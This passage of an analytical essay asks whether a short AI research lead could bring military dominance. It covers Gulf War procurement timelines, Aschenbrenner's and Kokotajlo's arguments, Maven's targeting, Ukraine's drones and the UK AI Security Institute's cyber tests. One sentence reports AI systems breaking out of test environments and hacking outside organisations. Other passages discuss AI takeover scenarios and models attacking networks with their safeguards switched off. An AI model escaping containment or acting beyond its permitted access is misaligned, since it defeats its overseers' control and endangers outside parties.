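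Predator, a drone that can stay over a target area for more than 20 hours, is better evidence, because the Air Force adopted it. It took six months to reach its first flight, according to the second volume of Van Atta and colleagues' history. The first volume says that users received it for trials in that time, but the second is more detailed and its account fits the other dates better. The Pentagon awarded the contract in January 1994 and eighteen months later, in July 1995, sent Predators to Albania to support operations in Bosnia.

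Predator was based on the Gnat 750, a drone that the CIA already used. The Gnat came from Amber, a DARPA project that began in 1984 and produced a drone able to fly for 38 hours. The Army and the Navy had preferred short-range drones, and the Pentagon cancelled Amber in 1990. Predator reached Bosnia eleven years after Amber began.

A new procedure also saved time. The Pentagon let commanders try prototypes of mature technology before it decided whether to buy them, and it excused the Predator drone project from much of the usual paperwork. The trials were still expensive, since two Predators were lost in 1995, one to hostile fire. Users found that the drone could not see through cloud and ice formed on its wings. The contractor added a radar and a de-icing system, and production began only after the trials.

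The F-117 program had less to reuse, mainly Have Blue and earlier work on flight controls and infrared targeting, so it took longer. It skipped the usual prototype stage and had Perry's protection, but still took almost five years from the decision to build the aircraft to the first operational unit.

### How much sooner could the force have been ready?

The delays suggest that the United States could have had something like the 1991 force by about 1987 or 1988. The Army might have had ATACMS in 1987 without the gap after the Assault Breaker tests. The Air Force would have had all its F-117s by about 1986 if they had been built twice as fast, and it could have bought many more laser pods in the early 1980s. GPS might have been ready by 1988, as the White House had forecast, if the program had had steady funding and a spare rocket.

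This is a rough estimate, because the programmes competed for the same budgets and doing everything at once would have been very expensive. JSTARS would probably still have been in testing, and the tank-seeking submunitions would not have been ready.

Some of the slowness was also deliberate. In 1969 congressional auditors found that estimated costs for 38 weapon systems were already 50 percent above the original contracts (Ortensie 2024, *Seventies’ Incidents Impacting Weapon System Acquisitions used in Desert Storm*). The Pentagon had been signing contracts for both development and production while the designs existed only on paper. David Packard, the new Deputy Secretary of Defense, introduced three formal decision points and encouraged contractors to build prototypes. These steps take time, but they can prevent a much longer delay later.

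The Hunter drone shows the risk of buying a system too soon. In 1992 it completed only 4 of 11 test flights in which one drone relayed signals from another. The Pentagon still ordered seven systems in early 1993 for $171 million. More faults appeared in the engines, software and data link, several drones crashed, and the Pentagon ended the programme in January 1996 after spending about $700 million.

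### What faster research would save

If AI speeds up research and design but leaves the other stages alone, the time saved depends mainly on how large a share research and design had to begin with. Suppose a system takes *T* years to reach its first unit, research and design take up a share *f* of that time, and AI makes that share *s* times faster. The new total is

*T*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

If *T* is nine years, as it was for the F-117, *f* is 0.4 and *s* is 10, then research and design fall from 3.6 years to about 0.4. The other 5.4 years do not change, so the total is about 5.8 years. Even if research and design took no time, the total would still be 5.4 years unless other stages also sped up.

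The other stages are therefore worth speeding up too. Making them only twice as fast, with no change in research, would cut the nine years to 6.3. That saves almost as much time as making research ten times faster. Doing both would cut the total to about 3.1 years.

The value of 0.4 for *f* is only an illustration. About half of the F-117's nine years came before the decision to build it, but that half included flight tests and negotiations with the Air Force as well as research. A tenfold speed-up would leave 7.4 years if *f* were 0.2 and 2.5 years if it were 0.8. For software that runs on existing equipment, *f* might be close to 0.8, while for a satellite system it would probably be closer to 0.2.

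The formula also assumes that each stage ends before the next begins, but in practice stages often overlap. Suppose design work takes 3.6 years, preparing the factory takes three, and both start at the same time. Doing the design work ten times faster then saves only 0.6 years, because preparing the factory still takes three. But better designs might need fewer test flights and less rework, so AI could shorten some later stages too.

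War can shorten the later stages even without AI, because officials approve in days what would otherwise take months, factories work through the night, and commanders accept a weapon after a handful of tests. These changes were enough to produce two GBU-28s from spare gun barrels in 33 days, but they could not have put the eight missing GPS satellites into orbit in that time.

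## How is the Gulf War used to argue that a short AI lead brings dominance?

In Situational Awareness, a series of essays on the future of AI published in June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner used Desert Storm to illustrate what a technological lead is worth. He argued that the coalition routed Iraq with a lead of a few decades, and that superintelligence, by which he meant AI much smarter than the smartest human scientists, could give a country a lead of that size within one to three years. The main objection is that the coalition's lead in 1991 was in forces already in the field, while an AI lead is at first only a lead in research.

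### Aschenbrenner's argument and its arithmetic

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In 1991 the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and that gap was decisive.
2. With superintelligence, a country could go through a century of military progress in less than a decade.
3. A country that had superintelligence one to three years before its rival would therefore open a gap of similar size.
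4. So a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's advantage over Iraq.

If a century of progress took a decade, each calendar year would bring ten years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner expects it to take less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years would equal more than 10 to 30 years of ordinary progress. The table converts each lead into years of ordinary progress at three speeds.

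| Lead | A century in 10 years | A century in 5 years | A century in 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 6 months | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 year | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 years | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 years | 30 | 60 | 120 |

At the slowest of these speeds, only a lead of two or three years matches the gap he sees in 1991. A one-year lead would match it only if a century of progress took five years or less. The rival also makes progress during this time. If it advances at the ordinary rate until it has superintelligence too, and then as fast as the leader, the gap settles at (*r* − 1)*L* years, where *r* is the speed-up and *L* is the lead in years. With *r* at 10, leads of one, two and three years produce gaps of 9, 18 and 27 years. Accounting for the rival's progress therefore reduces the gap only slightly, and by a smaller proportion as *r* grows.

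The figure of 20 to 30 years is loose. The coalition fought with aircraft as old as the B-52 and as new as the F-117, and Aschenbrenner does not explain how he arrived at a single number. He also understates the coalition's relative size. He writes that it barely equalled the Iraqis in numbers, or had fewer troops, when attacking prepared defences normally takes three to five times as many. But the coalition had more than three times as many troops in total as the Air Power Survey later estimated for the Iraqis. Many of these were sailors, aircrew and support troops, so the ratio at the front was lower, but the coalition was hardly outnumbered. If Biddle is right, the same technology would have achieved much less against an army that dug in properly and posted scouts.

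Aschenbrenner goes further and suggests that a lead of "mere months" might be enough. The Gulf War comparison does not support this, since six months at ten times the ordinary speed would produce only five years of progress. He argues instead that if AI took over AI research and improved itself very quickly, a few months might separate systems of roughly human ability from far more capable ones. The first superintelligences might then win before they were widely deployed, by disabling an enemy's forces through hacking, threatening its leaders with small drone swarms or designing biological weapons.

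He concedes that nobody knows "the limits of science and the many frictions that could slow things down", but argues that a decisive advantage requires nothing godlike and that older militaries would be outclassed within years. His wording also becomes more certain. In the Gulf War passage, a lead of one to three years "could" be decisive, while a few paragraphs later a couple of years "would mean complete dominance".

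Aschenbrenner has China in mind as the rival, and China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. He thinks superintelligence would probably overcome these too, with sensors that find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones that sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors for each missile. Desert Storm doesn't support this part of the argument. The closest it came to a test was the hunt for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, which failed. Much better sensors might make such a hunt succeed, but the evidence for that would have to come from somewhere other than the Gulf War.

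### Kokotajlo's twenty-year gap

Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar comparison in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. He now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. For the comparison, he listed technologies that he expected to matter in a conventional war in 2040, including guns that aim themselves, large drone swarms and cheap rockets that could carry troops across the world in minutes. He thought better command, intelligence and cyber systems would matter more than everything else on the list combined.

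Kokotajlo called the gap between these technologies and existing ones "small" because human engineers could close it in about 20 years. AI that was good at design but not godlike could probably close it much faster. He wrote that a side with such a lead would have an extremely large advantage, possibly enough for a small group to take over the world. He said he had no official expertise and guessed that an expert would strike out a third of the list. He also thought an AI takeover was much more likely to come through persuasion and politics than through war.

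His examples show how much the argument depends on quantity. He estimated that a thousand attack drones, at $10,000 each, would cost about as much as one tank. That is a good reason to expect drone swarms to be affordable, but a country would still have to manufacture them before they could help in a battle.

### The build-up in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario's August 2027, American defence officials begin to ask whether a six-month AI lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. OpenBrain is then about two months ahead, but its lead is likely to grow because its systems speed up research 25-fold and DeepCent's only tenfold.

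In the ending where the race continues, OpenBrain first uses its superintelligent system internally in November 2027. By the middle of 2028 the system promises the American military new weapons within a few months. Both governments set up special economic zones exempt from the usual regulations, where AI uses phones and augmented-reality glasses to direct human workers as they build factories. By the end of 2028 these zones produce a million robots a month. In 2029 both countries have swarms of insect-sized drones, new missiles and new interceptors.

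*AI 2027* therefore includes a very short build-up. About a year passes between the first superintelligence and large numbers of new weapons, whereas the F-117 took nine years to go from proposal to first unit. The American lead of two or three months also never brings a military victory. Both sides arm, and their AI systems then negotiate a settlement that serves neither country. In the other ending, an advanced system estimates that aggressive use of AI in the economy and the military could advance civilisation "by decades in a year or two". That is at least as fast as the rate Aschenbrenner assumed, although the estimate is fictional and covers civilisation as a whole.

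### What changed in 2026

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, released its next scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with this delay, economic growth roughly doubles every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

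The new scenario changes the advice much more than the view of what a lead is worth. In an interview that Lawfare published in August 2026, Kokotajlo said that China and Russia might fear an American superintelligence because it could undermine their governments, assassinate their leaders or start revolutions. None of those requires a large new army. He estimated that American companies lead China by something like six months, and that going from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would take a few months to a year, with a lot of uncertainty. At ten times the ordinary rate of progress, a six-month lead equals five years of ordinary progress, a quarter of the smallest gap in Aschenbrenner's comparison. Anyone who thinks six months would be decisive therefore has to assume much faster progress or a sudden jump in ability.

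AI company executives have made similar claims about speed. *AI 2027* cites an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts a century of technological progress in a decade. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), quotes Microsoft's chief executive on compressing 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The paper also warns that governments have no experience of "a century of military science occurring every decade".

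But in the OpenAI paper, Pruet and colleagues treat this speed as a possibility to prepare for. They distinguish a world in which AI's benefits grow gradually with resources from one in which they arrive abruptly, and connect the idea that a small lead is decisive with the abrupt case. By August 2026, some companies had also changed their public position on racing. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about a thousand AI company employees had signed a petition for governments to be able to slow development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. A company could support this petition and still believe that a lead would be very valuable.

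### A lead in research is not yet a gap in forces

Aschenbrenner's first premise is about a gap of 20 to 30 years in fielded military technology, while his conclusion is about a research lead of one to three years. His argument also needs the premise that the leader can turn its discoveries into usable forces before the rival catches up or finds a counter.

Suppose research runs at ten times the ordinary speed, the leader is two years ahead, and both sides need five years to turn a discovery into a fielded weapon. After two years the leader's research is 18 years ahead, but the balance between the two armies has not changed. The leader's first new weapons reach its troops in year five. By year seven the gap between the two sides' fielded weapons has reached 18 years, and the rival's first new weapons begin to arrive. If the rival needs only three years to field a discovery, both sides receive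 their first new weapons in year five, and the leader gains no military advantage from its two-year lead.

When both sides build equally slowly, the rival can use the delay to copy the designs, prepare defences or attack first. The objection is strongest against the claim about "mere months", because no major system in the American build-up before 1991 went from proposal to first unit in less than three years. Faster research alone would not have shortened that time much, because the later stages took so long.

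Aschenbrenner does consider production. When he imagines the twentieth century compressed into less than a decade, he describes fielded forces, such as "modern tank armies" and "armadas of supersonic fighter planes", and he expects robots to do the manufacturing. But faster production is a second assumption, and it could fail even if AI speeds up science exactly as he predicts. The submarine example in the OpenAI paper shows how far production could lag behind science. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the science would be about a century further on by 2040, but the US Navy would still not have finished deploying the twelve missile submarines it has already planned.

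Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging military technology in Biden's Pentagon, raised much the same objection in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*. He argued that the history of military innovation contradicts the idea that a technical breakthrough amounts to adoption by a government. He worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs but old budgeting systems and bureaucracy would delay their military use, while China would get there later but adopt faster. China would then be the rival in the example above that builds in three years. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on "the assimilation process", because AI is no use to a military that can't absorb it.

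### Electricity as a precedent

*Engines of Power* (2021), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, makes the best theoretical case for a long delay. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and delivers its full benefit only after people invent other things to go with it. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor, for example, saved little energy. Large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. American manufacturing therefore did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, about four decades after the main electrical inventions.

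Ding and Dafoe found similar delays in armed forces. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs in 1900 but still had only a "patchy global network" by 1914. Aircraft carried radios late in the First World War, with poor results, and Germany did not equip its air force with a complete set until 1938. Radar, which uses the reflection of radio waves that Hertz had discovered, became important only in the Second World War.

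Part of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Armed forces also needed electricians, but industry paid them better. The submarine, a narrower invention, spread much faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

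If AI follows electricity's timetable, starting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Ding and Dafoe offer this as an illustration and note that they studied only one technology in depth, that AI differs from electricity in important ways, and that new technologies may now be spreading faster than before.

Their theory describes what happens when an organisation has to absorb a general-purpose technology into everything it does. It applies less well when AI invents particular weapons, which is mostly what Aschenbrenner expects, because those weapons might spread as quickly as the submarine did. For them, the build-up before 1991 is a better guide than electricity, and it suggests a timescale closer to one decade than to four. A sufficiently capable AI might also do much of the complementary work itself, whereas people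 had to redesign the factories and train the electricians before electricity could be widely used.

Some of Ding and Dafoe's evidence supports the other side. Russia had hardly any military communications equipment at the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, and the Germans, who could read its marching orders, captured 100,000 men. No army had finished adopting electricity by then, but Germany's lead over Russia was large enough to contribute to Russia's defeat. Ding and Dafoe also reject the common view that general-purpose technologies spread so easily that they level the balance of power. They expect the advantage to go to countries with a broad industry and workforce in the technology, so on their theory a leader's advantage could arrive late and then last.

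### Could automated factories build the forces in time?

The most direct answer to the build-up objection is that AI would speed up manufacturing as well as research. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build more robot factories, and eventually millions of interceptors and billions of drones. If this happened quickly enough, the missing premise would be true.

How quickly the leader pulls ahead depends on the doubling time. If two countries start with equal industries, and each doubles its output every *d* years once it has the technology, a country that starts *L* years earlier will have 2^(*L*/*d*) times its rival's output. *AI 2027* assumes that a fully automated economy doubles in about a year, and faster while it can still trade with the ordinary economy. If *d* is one year, a six-month lead gives 1.4 times the rival's output, a one-year lead gives 2 times and a three-year lead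 gives 8 times. If output doubled every three months, a one-year lead would give 16 times the rival's output.

Aschenbrenner's growth figures are lower. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' "within at most a decade". At 30 percent a year, a three-year lead would make a country's economy about 2.2 times as large as an otherwise equal rival's. That is a big advantage, but the leader still couldn't ignore its rival. A decade is also much longer than the lead he is discussing.

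The countries may not start equal, either. Aschenbrenner himself writes that China is better than the United States at building things, and that over ten years it added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If China began with twice the industrial capacity of the United States and the doubling time were one year, a one-year American lead would only bring the two countries level.

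The factory reply therefore works only if the doubling time is short compared with the lead and the leader already has a strong industry. It also needs a government willing to remove permit and procurement rules, as the one in *AI 2027* does through special zones. Wartime history gives the reply some support. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year, according to figures that Ding and Dafoe cite. Britain achieved this without AI, but it took four years during a world war.

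### Could software replace the build-up?

A cyberattack needs almost no manufacturing. Once an AI system can find and exploit flaws in an opponent's networks, its owner can copy it in minutes, so the gap between research and use might nearly disappear. This makes cyberattacks the best support for Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive.

Such a cyberattack would work only if the opponent's forces depend on networks the attacker can enter, the damage lasts long enough to matter, and the defender does not repair its systems with similar tools. Horowitz told ChinaTalk that people sometimes overestimate how easily an attacker can break into any network it chooses, though he was discussing attacks on AI companies, not armed forces. He said Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, was very hard to achieve. His doubts look weaker since the summer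 of 2026, when AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, as Lawfare's interviewer noted. Disabling a whole military is a much larger task, and it is unclear whether such skills would be enough.

*AI 2027* makes a more cautious claim here than its fictional officials' worries suggest. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, American cyberattacks set the Chinese project back by 25 percent and later by 40 percent, but do not stop it. A note to the scenario also predicts that defence will eventually gain the upper hand as AI improves. An attacker would still need forces to exploit the confusion. In 1991 the coalition blinded much of Iraq's air defence network, but still needed weeks of bombing and a ground offensive to free Kuwait.

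AI might also shorten testing and training. It could test thousands of designs in simulation, correct most of the faults before anyone built a prototype, and train commanders in the new tactics. Lockheed's program for predicting radar echoes did something like this in 1975. But officials still wanted to see a full-scale aircraft fly, and the Navy found the Pioneer drone's faults only in service. Simulation could replace such trials only if it were accurate about conditions nobody has measured yet. Biddle's simulated reruns of the Battle of 73 Easting show how much the results can depend on a few assumptions about the enemy.

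Another way to shorten training is to make the weapon easier to use. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian pilots hit their targets with 15 to 20 percent of their attack drones. When AI guided the drone over the last stretch, the rate rose above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training. This shortened only the training stage for one weapon, and the pilots still needed a steady supply of drones.

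### Could a few systems be enough?

A country might not have to replace its whole force. About a hundred aircraft carried out most of the precision strikes on strategic targets in 1991, and a small number of AI-designed weapons might be just as valuable. Aschenbrenner's small drone swarms, aimed at an enemy's leaders, are one example. *AI 2027* suggests another, undersea drones that find and follow nuclear submarines. A country might need only a few thousand of these drones.

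This reply works only if the enemy's strength rests on a few targets that the attacker can find, and the attacker's conventional force is good enough to do everything else. Both conditions held when the coalition attacked Iraq's air defences. The coalition also had 38 days to go back to targets it had missed, and a war against a nuclear power would differ most in this respect. If the rival had ten missile submarines at sea, and the drones had a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would survive to fire its missiles.

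## How fast are armed forces putting AI into service now?

Armed forces are putting AI software into service much faster than AI-controlled machines. The US military used a language model in a war less than two years after adding it to its main targeting system, while its most expensive new weapons take about twelve years to reach a first unit. Cheap drones can arrive in months, as Ukraine has shown, but nearly all still need a human pilot. Cyberattack tools may spread fastest because they don't require new factories.

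### Maven and the war with Iran

Project Maven started in 2017, using computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to search drone video of the Middle East for possible militant hideouts. The data-analysis company Palantir later developed it into the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and recommends what to do about a target, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. In late 2024 engineers added Claude, Anthropic's language model. An operator can now use one system to identify a target, choose how to attack it and pass on the order.

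An official at the agency that analyses imagery for the Pentagon said that staffs once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, that computer vision raised this to 1,000, and that Claude raised it to 5,000, or one every 17 seconds around the clock. The official was speaking to Steckler (2026), a researcher who served as an Army aviation officer, for the Carnegie Endowment paper *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*.

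The number of strikes rose much less. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research centre. Breaking Defense reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled down. If Maven could really process 5,000 targets a day, the forces struck about 7 percent of that number, so something else must have limited the number of strikes, presumably the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets.

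The bombing lasted exactly as long as the coalition's bombing of Iraq before the ground offensive of 1991, but without a comparable result. Steckler concludes that AI made the strikes faster and more numerous but "neither led to strategic success nor changed the nature of how America fights". This conclusion is partly a judgement about the war's aims, and a slower targeting system would hardly have done better. Still, the outcome shows that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of whether a campaign is working.

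Faster targeting may also lead to more mistakes. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. According to media reports, the building had once been part of a military complex. It is not clear whether AI contributed to the mistake, which is under formal investigation. But if the same staff handle fifty times as many targets, they have far less time to notice when information about a target is out of date.

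Maven was nine years old when the war began, and Claude had been part of it for little more than a year. Adding Claude was a quick final step, like Boeing's one-year conversion of an existing nuclear cruise missile. Maven was also easy to adopt because a central headquarters could order its use. AI software has been harder to introduce elsewhere. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based update because of doubts about using it in combat. The manager of an Army AI project said the same year that the Army's data were in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

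### Twelve years for a major weapon

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, puts the expected time from the start of a major programme to its first usable capability at just over 12 years, more than in the previous year's review. The 43 major programmes that had already reached initial operational capability took 11 years on average, and another 17 that had set a date expected to average about 12.4 years. The average for all 60 is about 11.4 years, so the 12-year figure seems to describe mainly the unfinished programmes. The 12-year figure may still be too low, because it leaves out six programmes that had yet to set new dates, most of them after long delays.

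The six systems behind Desert Storm took a median of 13 years from the first serious proposal, while GAO starts counting later, when a programme formally begins. The two groups also contain different weapons, but the figures give no evidence that the Pentagon has become faster since the 1980s. The Air Force spent more than 13 years and $7 billion on a new ground control system for GPS before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

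The Pentagon has a faster acquisition route, meant to produce a prototype or a fielded system within five years. Of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technology, and some have ended without producing anything a unit could use. The Army also made the mistake of starting with immature technology on the Aquila drone in 1979.

GAO's figures cover only the most expensive weapons, such as submarines and large missiles. An AI-designed submarine would have to go through the same process unless the government changed it, but a small drone should be much quicker to field.

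### What Replicator promised and delivered

In 2023 the Biden administration announced the Replicator programme, which was to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems to the forces within 18 to 24 months. By the deadline of August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds, according to Steckler. Most were Switchblades, small drones that carry a warhead into the target. Each costs about $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

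The Switchblade already existed, so slow research cannot explain the shortfall. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed procurement. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, had drawn on the services' budgets to avoid creating a new bureaucracy. But that money came with their existing contracting arrangements, and a committee of the services chose the aircraft. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade aircraft and its munition. American factories had little spare capacity, and units received the drones without new guidance on how to use them.

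A much smaller project did better. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone called LUCAS. American forces were using it against Iran less than a year later. The engineers had copied the Iranian Shahed, so they started from something that already worked, as the builders of the GBU-28 bomb did in 1991. It is not yet clear how many drones the company could build.

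### Eight barriers to autonomous drones

Steckler sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones, which can navigate and make decisions without a pilot, into eight overlapping groups. He expects that a total war with a rival such as China would reduce most of them. The last column of the table combines that general forecast with his comments on each obstacle.

| Barrier | How it slows autonomous drones | Effect of a major war |
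|---|---|---|
| Technology | Small drones cannot carry the computers and sensors they would need | More research money, but no overnight solution |
| Culture | Officers prefer the aircraft and tactics on which they built their careers | Mostly removed |
| Bureaucracy | Buying rules are slow and several offices share responsibility | Mostly removed |
| Politics | Congress protects older programmes and passes budgets late | Mostly removed |
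| Industry | The United States lacks factories and relies on Chinese parts | Largely remains |
| Testing | Proving that a machine is reliable can take years | Much shorter for cheap drones, less so for complex ones |
| Integration | Units need new training, tactics, supplies and control of airspace | Largely remains |
| Oversight | People must approve the use of force | Somewhat faster, but remains |

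The Army's helicopter units show how long the cultural barrier can last. In Iraq in 2006, crews paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, which their commander said raised the share of successful missions from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed, but the Army kept the pairing until 2025. Steckler's squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to pairing helicopters with drones.

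The main technical barrier is size and weight. The best object-recognition models that fit on a drone perform about 30 percent worse than the laboratory versions. A large unmanned aircraft has room for better computers and sensors, so Steckler expects useful autonomy there fairly soon. He thinks the Army may end up with many cheap drones that people control and far fewer large autonomous ones.

War would probably help industry least. China supplies 90 percent of the commercial drones sold in the United States, as well as many of the batteries and rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States was "literally 100 times more expensive" because of limits on Chinese components in weapons. A war with China would presumably cut off these supplies just as demand rose.

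Testing and training also take time, even when nobody is obstructing them. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, flew in 2013, a year after the contract, but was not cleared for operations until 2019. In May 2023 the United States agreed to send F-16s to Ukraine. The aircraft was proven, the pilots were experienced and the country was at war, but the first F-16s did not arrive until August 2024, and Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

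Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep some of the barriers. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent, and two former directors warned that new weapons might fail when soldiers needed them. Most of the barriers on Steckler's list would have been familiar to anyone who worked on JSTARS. He bases the list on interviews and his own service, and he does not estimate how many years of delay each barrier causes.

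### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine is the closest thing to a test of how a war for survival affects these barriers. It makes hundreds of thousands of drones a month and uses about 9,000 a day. Before 2022, testing and approving a new unmanned system took one to two years, and Ukraine has cut this to as little as two weeks. The drones are so cheap that a bad one does little harm, and one soldier told Steckler that "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

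Even there, senior commanders at first resisted small drones that pilots fly by video, and later ones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, because they looked crude. Russia gained an early advantage before demand from the front overcame these doubts.

A growing number of drones in Ukraine trail a cable that links them to their pilots, because jamming can cut a radio link. Many companies are working on drones that would make their own decisions and need no link, but the solution that spread was the cable, which worked immediately and kept a pilot in control.

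AI has helped with narrower tasks, such as holding a drone on its chosen target after the link fails. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, supplies a guidance module for $300 a drone. A CSIS report from March 2025 found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Joshi's figures were similar. At the midpoints of the CSIS ranges, an army needs a fifth as many drones to get the same number to their targets. But soldiers say a pilot needs roughly three months to become even minimally effective, because most of the flight still depends on skill. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025.

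Ukraine built a very large drone force within about four years of Russia's invasion, without waiting for autonomy. Unlike the United States, it can use cheap Chinese parts and hire workers at low wages. One Ukrainian manufacturer pays its average worker $500 a month, about a tenth of what a comparable American earns.

### Cost and organisational change

Horowitz, who doubted that AI breakthroughs would quickly reach the US military, has a broader theory that fits these cases well. According to his adoption-capacity theory, how quickly armed forces adopt an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much they must reorganise to use it. A rich country can buy an expensive weapon that suits its existing units, but money helps less when a weapon requires new kinds of unit, new careers and new tactics. A cheap innovation that fits existing habits should spread fastest.

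Adding Claude to Maven needed little reorganisation, because the same headquarters did the same job faster. The $300 guidance module fits a drone that pilots already fly. Replicator was also affordable for a country that spends about $1 trillion a year on defence, but the services bought the drones through their old procedures and gave units no new doctrine. A force built around autonomous machines would need far larger changes, including rules for when a machine may fire. The theory predicts the order in which innovations should spread but not the dates, so it doesn't show whether the slowest would take five years or twenty.

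The Pentagon is now trying to change how its forces are organised. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through all the services. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct American forces (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service would also set up its own command beneath it (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth promised "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

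A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a timetable for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. It aims for initial operational capability by 1 October 2027. Congress has to authorise a new combatant command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if no law is passed in time.

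Here "initial operational capability" describes a headquarters, so meeting the deadline would not mean that units had large numbers of autonomous weapons. Putting one organisation in charge might prevent the divided responsibility that hampered Replicator, although the F-35 fighter programme has had a single joint office since 2001 and still had more than a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

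### Cyber operations

The strongest evidence for rapid military use of AI comes from tests of hacking ability, which has grown within months. In February 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the newer rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the older rate.

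The AI Security Institute also builds simulated networks for models to attack. In April it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, in three of ten attempts. The institute then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had compromised Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never compromised it.

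Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do that only about one time in twenty, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. But the runs covered only one network, and others may be much harder.

The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, but that matters less, since a government attacking an enemy with its own model would do the same.

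Results on real software and hardware were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the company's "Hard" challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges.

These results make it plausible that a country with such a model could break into many ordinary networks quickly and cheaply. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168. Armed forces depend on ports, railways and contractors whose networks probably resemble the simulated one. GAO also warns that a cyberattack could stop any weapon that relies on software from completing its mission.

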